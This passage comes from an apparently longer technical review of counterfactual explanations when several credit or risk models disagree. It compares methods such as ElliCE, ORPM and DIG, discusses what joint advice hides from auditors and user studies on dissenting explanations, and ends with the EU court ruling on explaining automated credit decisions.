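| Home-equity credit | ElliCE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3.5–5.1 |
| | Interval abstractions | 100 | 100 | 96 | 4.0–5.7 |
| | T:Rex | 83 | 1 | 0 | 2.8–3.1 |
| Diabetes | ElliCE | 98 | 99 | 98 | 2.2–3.2 |
| | T:Rex | 94 | 90 | 94 | 2.5–4.2 |
| | ROAR | 86 | 40 | 31 | 1.9 |
| | PROPLACE | 48 | 19 | 8 | 2.0 |

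ElliCE was also fast, taking 1.8 seconds on the home-equity data, against 7 for T:Rex and 242 for interval abstractions. The comparison with ROAR and PROPLACE suggests that some of its advantage in validity comes from larger changes, but on the diabetes data it achieved higher validity than T:Rex with smaller ones. ElliCE's average distance depends on which alternative models it was tested against, apparently because the researchers tuned the tolerance separately for each test. A bank would have to choose a tolerance without knowing what its next model will be.

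### A list of models of any kind

Jabbari takes a different approach, which requires a finite list of models but allows them to be of different types. The applicant has a budget, which is the largest change she can make. Within that budget, the ORPM algorithm looks for the change whose worst result across the models is as good as possible:

1. Give every model the same weight.
2. Find the affordable change with the lowest weighted average loss, where a model's loss is high if its score is far from approval.
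3. Increase the weights of the models with the highest losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

For example, suppose the first change has a loss of 0.1 for model 1 and 0.6 for model 2. With a learning rate of 1, the algorithm multiplies the models' weights by $e^{0.1}$ and $e^{0.6}$ and rescales them to add up to 1. The weights go from 0.5 each to 0.38 and 0.62, so the next search gives more weight to model 2.

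If the losses are convex, as they can be for linear models, the average of the proposed changes approaches the best compromise. For $n$ models and $T$ rounds, with losses between 0 and 1, the remaining gap is at most $2\sqrt{\ln n/T}$ plus the average error of the searches in step 2. This limit is loose (about 0.25 for 24 models and 200 rounds), but in practice the advice usually stopped improving much earlier. The guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks, because step 2 then uses a local search that may miss the best change.

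Advice that works for every model on a list can still fail for models outside it. Jabbari compared ORPM with a version of ElliCE with the same budget. ORPM looked for advice that would work for 24 listed linear models, while ElliCE aimed for advice that would work for every model in its ellipsoid. Jabbari tested both methods' advice on the 24 listed models and on 50 new ones from an ellipsoidal approximation of the Rashomon set. The table gives the percentage of people whose advice worked for every model.

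| Dataset | Budget | ORPM, 24 listed models | ORPM, 50 new models | ElliCE, 24 listed models | ElliCE, 50 new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2 | 57.0 | 35.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 2 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 33.5 | 39.5 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 76.5 | 89.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 50 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

On Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset, ORPM's advice satisfied all the listed models for every person, but it never satisfied all 50 new models. A single rejection counts as a failure, so most of the new models may still have accepted the advice. In a similar test with neural networks, Jabbari adapted a method by Leofante and colleagues that finds the nearest point approved by every listed network. At most 2% of the resulting counterfactuals satisfied all 50 new networks, which is expected because these points normally lie right on a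 listed network's boundary.

### Strict models and conflicting models

Joint advice can be out of reach because one of the models is very strict, or because the models want different things. Jabbari's experiments help to separate these causes. For each person, they check whether an affordable change exists for a typical model, for every model if each may have its own change, and for every model with one common change. The results for German credit with a budget of 2 were:

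| Models | Average success for one model | Every model, separate changes | Every model, one common change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 linear models | 92.5% | 64.4% | 57.2% |
| 12 decision trees | 99.5% | 94.5% | 53.4% |

For the linear models, most of the drop occurs before a common change is required, because many people can't satisfy the strictest of the 24 models within the budget, even with advice written for that model alone. For the trees, nearly everyone can satisfy each tree separately, but only about half can satisfy all of them at once. This 41-point difference shows how often the trees' requirements conflict within the budget. When the budget is raised from 2 to 3, a common change exists for 90.9% of people.

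The conflict in these experiments is partly deliberate, because Jabbari trained some of the models on random subsets of the features to make them more diverse. At least half of the models, but not necessarily all, had rejected each person in the tests, so some of the conflict may involve models that already approved the person and would have rejected them after the proposed change.

A change that satisfies every model can be harder for some groups to achieve than for others. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, with 12 trees and a budget of 1, people under 40 succeeded less often than older people. The gap was 6.7 percentage points for an average single tree and 29.5 points for a change that satisfied all 12.

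### What joint advice hides from an auditor

An applicant who follows jointly valid advice is protected if the bank switches between the models the advice covers. But neither she nor an auditor can tell from (4, 4) alone that the models conflict, because a single model that requires both income and savings would have the same counterfactual.

Jointly valid advice may hide a conflict that an auditor ought to know about. Suppose one model approves anyone who earns at least £40,000, while another requires £40,000 from men and £50,000 from women. For a woman who earns £30,000, with her sex held fixed, the advice that is valid for both models is to earn £50,000. This doesn't reveal that the first model would have approved her at £40,000, which would lead an auditor to check how the second treats men. Jabbari warns that giving robust advice does not mean endorsing the models or their criteria,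 and that institutions remain responsible for checking them for discrimination.

Joint advice can also mislead the applicant about her own case. If the bank uses only model 1, following (4, 4) means saving an extra £20,000 that the model ignores. These savings would protect her if the bank changed models, but it may never do so. If the bank approves only people whom both models approve, (4, 4) is the exact counterfactual for its rule, and she needs the extra savings.

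Understanding a model's boundary and advising a person, the two purposes that Pawelczyk and colleagues distinguish, therefore require different information. A bank can give the applicant one recommendation and give the auditor each model's counterfactual, along with a table showing which models approve each one. Argumentative ensembling already requires this table, because it tests every counterfactual on every model, but its result omits the models it did not select. In the loan example, it returns models 1 and 3 but not model 2. For 30 models, the full table has 900 entries per applicant, so an auditor would probably begin with the cases where the largest consistent group is much smaller than the majority.

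## Whether disagreement helps in choosing a model or trusting a prediction

Suppose two models both reject an applicant but have different counterfactuals for her. Before a bank can use this to choose between the models, or to decide whether to trust the rejection, four things have to be true:

1. The counterfactuals differ because the models differ, and not because of the explanation method.
2. The models differ on inputs that occur, or soon will.
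3. The difference is related to which model is better, or to whether the rejection is correct.
4. Somebody can act on the information at a reasonable cost.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. For example, a real difference between the models may involve a kind of person who never applies, or it may involve many applicants but not indicate which model treats them correctly.

### Tests with a known answer

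The best evidence that counterfactuals can reveal a real difference comes from tests in which Artelt and colleagues knew what had changed. In one, the house-price test, they split the data by nitric oxide (NOX) level, and the counterfactuals changed almost only in NOX. The models were linear regressions that predict a price, so a counterfactual was a house with a predicted price within 5 units of a target of 20.

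This result may be less impressive than it looks. NOX levels in the data are fractions of a unit, so a change of one unit is very large. Unless the researchers rescaled the features, a linear model would probably give NOX a much larger weight per unit than any other feature. With Manhattan distance, the nearest counterfactual would then change mainly NOX under both models, whichever feature the researchers used to split the data. Repeating the test with a split on another feature would show whether this happened.

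Artelt and colleagues also tested a way to pick the most informative inputs for comparing two models, ranking them by the angle between the gradients of the models' scores. In the artificial test with 200 points, the ten highest-ranked points showed the same change as the full set, with less noise. This could save an expert a lot of reading. But the ranking selects the points where the models differ most, so it would exaggerate the difference even between two nearly identical models.

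None of these tests selected pairs of models that agree. The house-price test used all the test data, and another test deliberately used disagreements. For that test, researchers trained classifiers on measurements from different dates to recognise three types of coffee bean from the light the beans reflect at different wavelengths. They then explained the samples that the June model labelled correctly and an August model got wrong. Only a few wavelengths accounted for the consistent differences.

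The tests also don't show how often the comparison would report a change when there is none, so it needs a control, such as rerunning the generator on a single model.

### Whether the contested inputs occur

Agreement on a whole test set limits how often two models can disagree in practice. Suppose they give the same labels to 1,000 randomly chosen applicants. We can then be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.3% of the population the applicants came from, because a higher rate would produce at least one disagreement in the sample more than 95% of the time. If so, their accuracies on that population differ by less than 0.3 percentage points, however different their counterfactuals are.

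The limit no longer applies when the population changes, for example because many rejected applicants follow advice to raise their incomes but don't save more.

Models that agree only on one applicant may disagree about many others. Renard and colleagues found that pools of classifiers whose performance differed by less than 5% gave conflicting labels to between 11% and 29% of validation cases, depending on the dataset. To find where such conflicts lie, they developed an algorithm called DIG, which searches between training examples:

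1. Connect each training example to nearby examples with a different predicted label, or to any nearby example if the models disagree about one of the two.
2. Label the midpoint of each connection with every model.
3. Split the connection there and repeat, which narrows down the stretch where the models disagree.

The model that requires an income of 4 and the one that requires savings of 4 both reject an applicant with (income, savings) of (3, 2) and approve one with (4.5, 8). A single test at the midpoint, (3.75, 5), reveals a conflict, because only the savings model approves it. Both models reject the next midpoint on one side, (3.375, 3.5), and approve the one on the other, (4.125, 6.5), so the conflict lies between these two points.

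For a new case, DIG reports the nearest ranges of values where the models disagree. In Renard and colleagues' example, a data scientist learns that a bank's model rejected a 38-year-old and that comparable models disagree about similar applicants aged 38 to 40.

Depending on the dataset, the models truly disagreed along 83% to 97% of the length of the stretches that DIG found. DIG was less reliable at predicting which new cases the models would disagree about. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms and is at most 1, was 0.97 on an artificial dataset but between 0.45 and 0.71 on the others. Starting from real examples also doesn't guarantee that the inputs between them are realistic. For example, the midpoint between a student and a pensioner may have a combination of features that no real person has.

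Gemou and colleagues address realism by separating label changes that end near real examples of the new label from those that end where such examples are sparse. Models differed in how many of each kind they had. However, even an endpoint near real examples is only an embedding, which may not match any actual image or text.

A bank can check for disagreement more directly by running both models on recent applications and counting how many they label differently. It doesn't need explanations or to know who repaid. Counterfactuals can also warn the bank about future applications on which the models may disagree, and describe what those applications have in common.

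### Stable explanations and correct labels

When two models give an applicant the same label, both are right or both are wrong, so choosing between them can't make the decision about her more accurate. Differences between their counterfactuals can help the bank choose a model only if they reveal something about other applicants. These differences can help the bank decide whether to trust the shared label only if they are more common when that label is wrong.

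In March 2026, Thackshanaramana proposed an Explanation Reliability Score for cases where several models agree on the label. For $k$ models, it is the average correlation between their explanations:

$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}(x)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}(x)$ is Spearman's rank correlation between the SHAP values of models $i$ and $j$ for the input $x$. Thackshanaramana recommends reporting an explanation with confidence if the score is above 0.7, calling it tentative between 0.5 and 0.7, and not treating any single explanation as definitive below 0.5. In an example from the COMPAS data, a defendant whom all five models rated high-risk has a score of 0.38, so the case would go to a human reviewer.

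To test the score, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four models and checked whether the explanation from a fifth agreed. It did in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7, but in only 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5. The score therefore seems useful for predicting whether another model of a similar kind would have a similar explanation. Thackshanaramana describes it as a heuristic without formal guarantees. The thresholds came from the same analysis that tested them, so the rates may be lower on new data.

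The score also depends heavily on which models are compared. Dropping logistic regression to compare only the four tree ensembles would have raised the average correlation in the main study from 0.57 to 0.68 without changing any model's explanation. A bank could raise its scores by comparing only similar models.

A high score also doesn't show that the label is correct. Suppose 95% of borrowers from one branch repaid their loans, because its staff turned away risky customers before they applied. Only 40% of those who applied elsewhere repaid. Five models all learn to approve everyone from this branch and reject everyone else. Their score is 1, because they have the same labels, the same SHAP values and the same counterfactual for a rejected applicant, which is to apply through the branch.

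If the branch then stops screening its customers and their repayment rate falls to 40%, 60% of the people the models approve will default, but the score will still be 1. Adding a sixth model that relies on income, and whose explanations have no correlation with the others', would lower the score to 0.67 even if the new model were the only good one, because 5 of the 15 pairs would have a correlation of zero.

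Two models can also both be right when their explanations have nothing in common. Income and savings, for example, may both be good evidence of whether someone will repay a loan. If one model uses income and the other uses savings, both may correctly reject an applicant who has little of either.

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) made explanations agree more by adding a term to a neural network's training that rewards similar explanations from two attribution methods. On California housing data, a measure of agreement between two other methods, LIME and SmoothGrad, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, the extra term lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

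The explanations kept some meaning. When the researchers added random features to the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of them in its top five for 9.1% of inputs, compared with 11.8% after ordinary training. But the extra term rewards agreement whether or not the shared explanation is based on a sound rule. The experiment compared methods of explaining one network, not explanations of different models, though a developer could probably train several models to agree in much the same way.

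### Disagreement as a warning of errors or changed data

Disagreement between explanations could still be a useful statistical warning if it is more common when the models' shared label is wrong. Research on related signals gives some reason to look for this pattern, but doesn't establish that it exists.

The closest work combines models with different explanations. In *A 6 or a 9?*, Zuin and Veloso (2025) train many models on random subsets of the features and keep those that perform about equally well. They group the models by their SHAP values, then select some that have contrasting explanations and respond differently when the test data is altered. The selected models vote on each case. If a few features become unreliable, models that use other features may still be right.

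Zuin and Veloso report that these ensembles beat leading alternatives when there were many good models to choose from, and that they remained the best in most tests with changed data. The largest improvements were above 0.20 in AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. This suggests that a variety of explanations can help in building an ensemble. But the models were also selected for responding differently to altered data, which may account for some of the improvement. Once the ensemble is in use, its warning signal is a split vote, so it gives no warning when all the models agree on a label for different reasons.

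Detectron, a method for detecting harmful changes in data, also relies on conflicting labels. As *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes it, the method trains a second model, called a critic, to disagree with the deployed model on new, unlabelled cases. If the critic disagrees much more often than it would on familiar data, the deployed model's labels for the new cases are probably unreliable.

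Explanations can reveal a change in the data that the distribution of predictions does not. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example with a model that adds two features, $x_1 + x_2$. In the training data, $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, while in the new data the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but the explanations change because the contributions of the two features are swapped. The true outcome still depends on $x_1 + x_2$, so the model is as accurate as before, and the change in explanations does not mean that the predictions have become worse. The example involves only one model, so it is not a case of disagreement between models.

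None of these three works uses counterfactuals, and none tests whether differing explanations predict errors when the models agree on the label. To test this, researchers would need to take cases with a shared label and compare error rates where the counterfactuals differ and where they match. They would also have to account for how close the models' scores are to the threshold, since borderline scores are already a cheap warning sign. The following numbers are invented:

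| | All cases | Different counterfactuals | Same counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores far from the threshold | 25 errors in 500 (5%) | 5 errors in 100 (5%) | 20 errors in 400 (5%) |
| Scores near the threshold | 125 errors in 500 (25%) | 100 errors in 400 (25%) | 25 errors in 100 (25%) |
| Total | 150 errors in 1,000 (15%) | 105 errors in 500 (21%) | 45 errors in 500 (9%) |

In every row except the bottom one, the error rate is the same whether or not the counterfactuals differ, so someone who already knows the scores would learn nothing from comparing the counterfactuals. They look very informative only in the bottom row, where the error rate more than doubles when they differ.

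### Finding out which model is right

When two models disagree, their counterfactuals don't show which one is right. If one model would approve an applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 2 and the other would reject her, a bank needs other evidence to choose between them, such as knowledge of lending or the repayment records of similar people.

Artelt and colleagues give an example of how such knowledge can be used. They fitted a decision tree to German credit data on people aged up to 35, then refitted it to people of all ages. In a few cases, the counterfactual for the refitted tree was to ask for a larger loan. The researchers considered this inappropriate because a bank that thinks a loan is too risky should not approve a larger one for the same person.

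To fix this, they retrained the tree with constraints on its counterfactuals. The method adds altered inputs to the training data, along with the labels the model should give them. For example, a developer could take a rejected application, increase the size of the loan, and add the result with the label "reject". After the retraining, a larger loan almost never reversed a rejection. The researchers do not report how the constraints affected the tree's accuracy.

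A lending expert could have objected to the refitted tree from its counterfactuals alone. Comparing it with the old tree is still useful because it highlights what has changed, which matters when there are too many explanations to read. But expert knowledge settles only clear cases. An expert may have no strong view on whether income or savings matters more, and the data scientists in the survey on conflicting explanations often just preferred whichever explanation matched their intuition.

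New labels can settle less obvious disagreements. Renard and colleagues found that their models of Boston house prices disagreed strongly about areas with high crime rates, which the training data covered poorly. They suggest collecting more examples from such areas, but did not test whether this helps in choosing a model.

Cases on which two models disagree should help in choosing between them. With two possible labels, exactly one model is right about each contested case, while both are right or both are wrong about every other case. Suppose a bank obtains the true outcomes of 20 contested cases and one model is right about 15 of them. If each model were equally likely to be right about any contested case, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. If the models disagree about 1% of applicants, the bank would need the outcomes of about 2,000 randomly chosen applicants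 to get 20 contested cases, and the other 1,980 would not help it choose between the models.

The bank can start from a counterfactual when choosing cases to label, but it should collect the labels further inside the contested region, because the counterfactual itself lies right at one model's boundary. Suppose that for applicants at (4, 2), the income model predicts a 50% chance of repayment and the savings model predicts 20%. Out of ten such applicants, the models predict about five and two repayments, a difference that chance could easily account for. For applicants at (6, 2), the income model might predict 90% and the savings model still 20%. The predictions are then nine and two repayments, so ten outcomes would probably be enough to tell which model is more accurate there.

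The bank also has to find real people near that point, lend to some that one of its models rejects, and wait to see who repays. If it lends only to people its current model approves, it will never learn whether the other model was right about the people the current model rejects. The bank has to weigh the cost of collecting this repayment data against the benefit, which is small if contested cases are rare.

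Accuracy is not the only reason to prefer a model, and Gemou and colleagues suggest that counterfactual behaviour could also inform the choice. Whether it is good for a model's labels to be easy to change depends on how the model is used. A bank might prefer such a model because more rejected applicants could realistically earn an approval, while a company that screens for fraud would worry that small changes to a transaction could hide a crime. Comparing counterfactuals can help developers choose a model once they have decided which behaviour they want.

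### What people do with a second explanation

A doctor or loan officer who gets advice from a model has to judge when to follow it. Following wrong advice is called overreliance. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested whether an explanation from a second model that disagrees with the first can reduce overreliance.

In their experiment, participants had to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The main model was a linear classifier with 87% accuracy, and the dissenting model was a neural network with 79%. From the 32 test reviews that the two models labelled differently, the researchers selected 20, of which the main model had labelled 12 correctly and 8 incorrectly. The explanations highlighted words that LIME identified as evidence for a label. Each of the 178 participants whose answers counted saw the same reviews with one of four kinds of help:

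- the main model's label only;
- its label and the words that supported it;
- its label, the words that supported it, and the dissenting model's label with the words that supported that;
- its label and the words that counted for and against it, all from the main model.

Participants who saw the dissenting model followed the main model's wrong labels significantly less often than those who saw only the words supporting its label. They also followed wrong labels less often than those who saw evidence for and against the label from the main model alone, so the benefit didn't come just from seeing more highlighted words. A single supporting explanation did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation, although the researchers had expected it to.

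Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. This suggests that participants who saw the dissenting model also rejected more of the main model's correct labels. With 12 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, a fall of 15 percentage points in overreliance leaves accuracy unchanged if participants also follow correct labels 10 points less often. Participants reported the least trust in the main model when they saw the dissenting one. Lower trust was reasonable for these 20 reviews, because the main model was right about only 60% of them, but it doesn't show that participants learned to recognise which labels were wrong.

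The second model's label may also have mattered more than its explanation. No group saw the dissenting label without highlighted words, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. If the label alone reduces overreliance, the same approach would not help when both models agree.

It is hard to predict how people would react to two models that give the same label for different reasons. They might trust the label more because two different reasons support it, which would be a mistake if both models had learned from the same misleading data. Or they might conclude that neither model is reliable, even when both reasons are good. Reingold and colleagues mention counterfactual explanations as a direction for future research, but their study did not include any. Artelt and colleagues also left a user study of their comparisons to future work.

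Other experiments that Reingold and colleagues review suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on whether people can check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) found that explanations reduced overreliance in maze tasks, where a person can follow the suggested path and see whether it leads out. Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review and found that explanations improved people's accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong.

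Anyone with access to the model can easily check whether a counterfactual changes the label by entering the altered input. A successful check doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid, but it risks making a loan officer more confident in the rejection.

Disagreement is also easy to produce. Reingold and colleagues retrained a neural network on one test review at a time to change its label for that review. They succeeded for roughly 80% of the reviews while keeping the network's accuracy at about 88%. If a developer can produce an accurate model that disagrees in most cases, a user learns very little about a particular case from the fact that one exists. A warning is more informative if the developer chooses the second model in advance and uses it for everyone.

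### Costs and the duty to explain

Comparing two models during development takes fairly little effort, but showing users several models' answers in a working product takes more. Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems*, argue that using several models could correct both excessive and insufficient trust in AI. They also warn that it requires more computation, slows down responses, and forces developers to validate every model again after an update. Conflicting answers may also confuse people and erode their trust. These arguments are based on design principles, not data from users.

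A rejected applicant can do less with a comparison of models than a developer can, because she doesn't choose the bank's model. She needs to know how the model that rejected her works. European law helps her somewhat, as *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on its judgment in case C-203/22, explains. In that case, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

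The Court held that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of information a counterfactual gives.

A single counterfactual may not be enough either, since it leaves out any data that the model used but that were already good enough. Because the duty concerns the procedure actually applied, it seems unlikely to entitle her to counterfactuals from models that the company considered but did not use. If several models vote on each application, however, the vote is part of that procedure, so the explanation should describe what would change its result.

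If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the Court of Justice requires it to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An authority that receives the model itself could test a counterfactual on it, which the applicant usually can't do.
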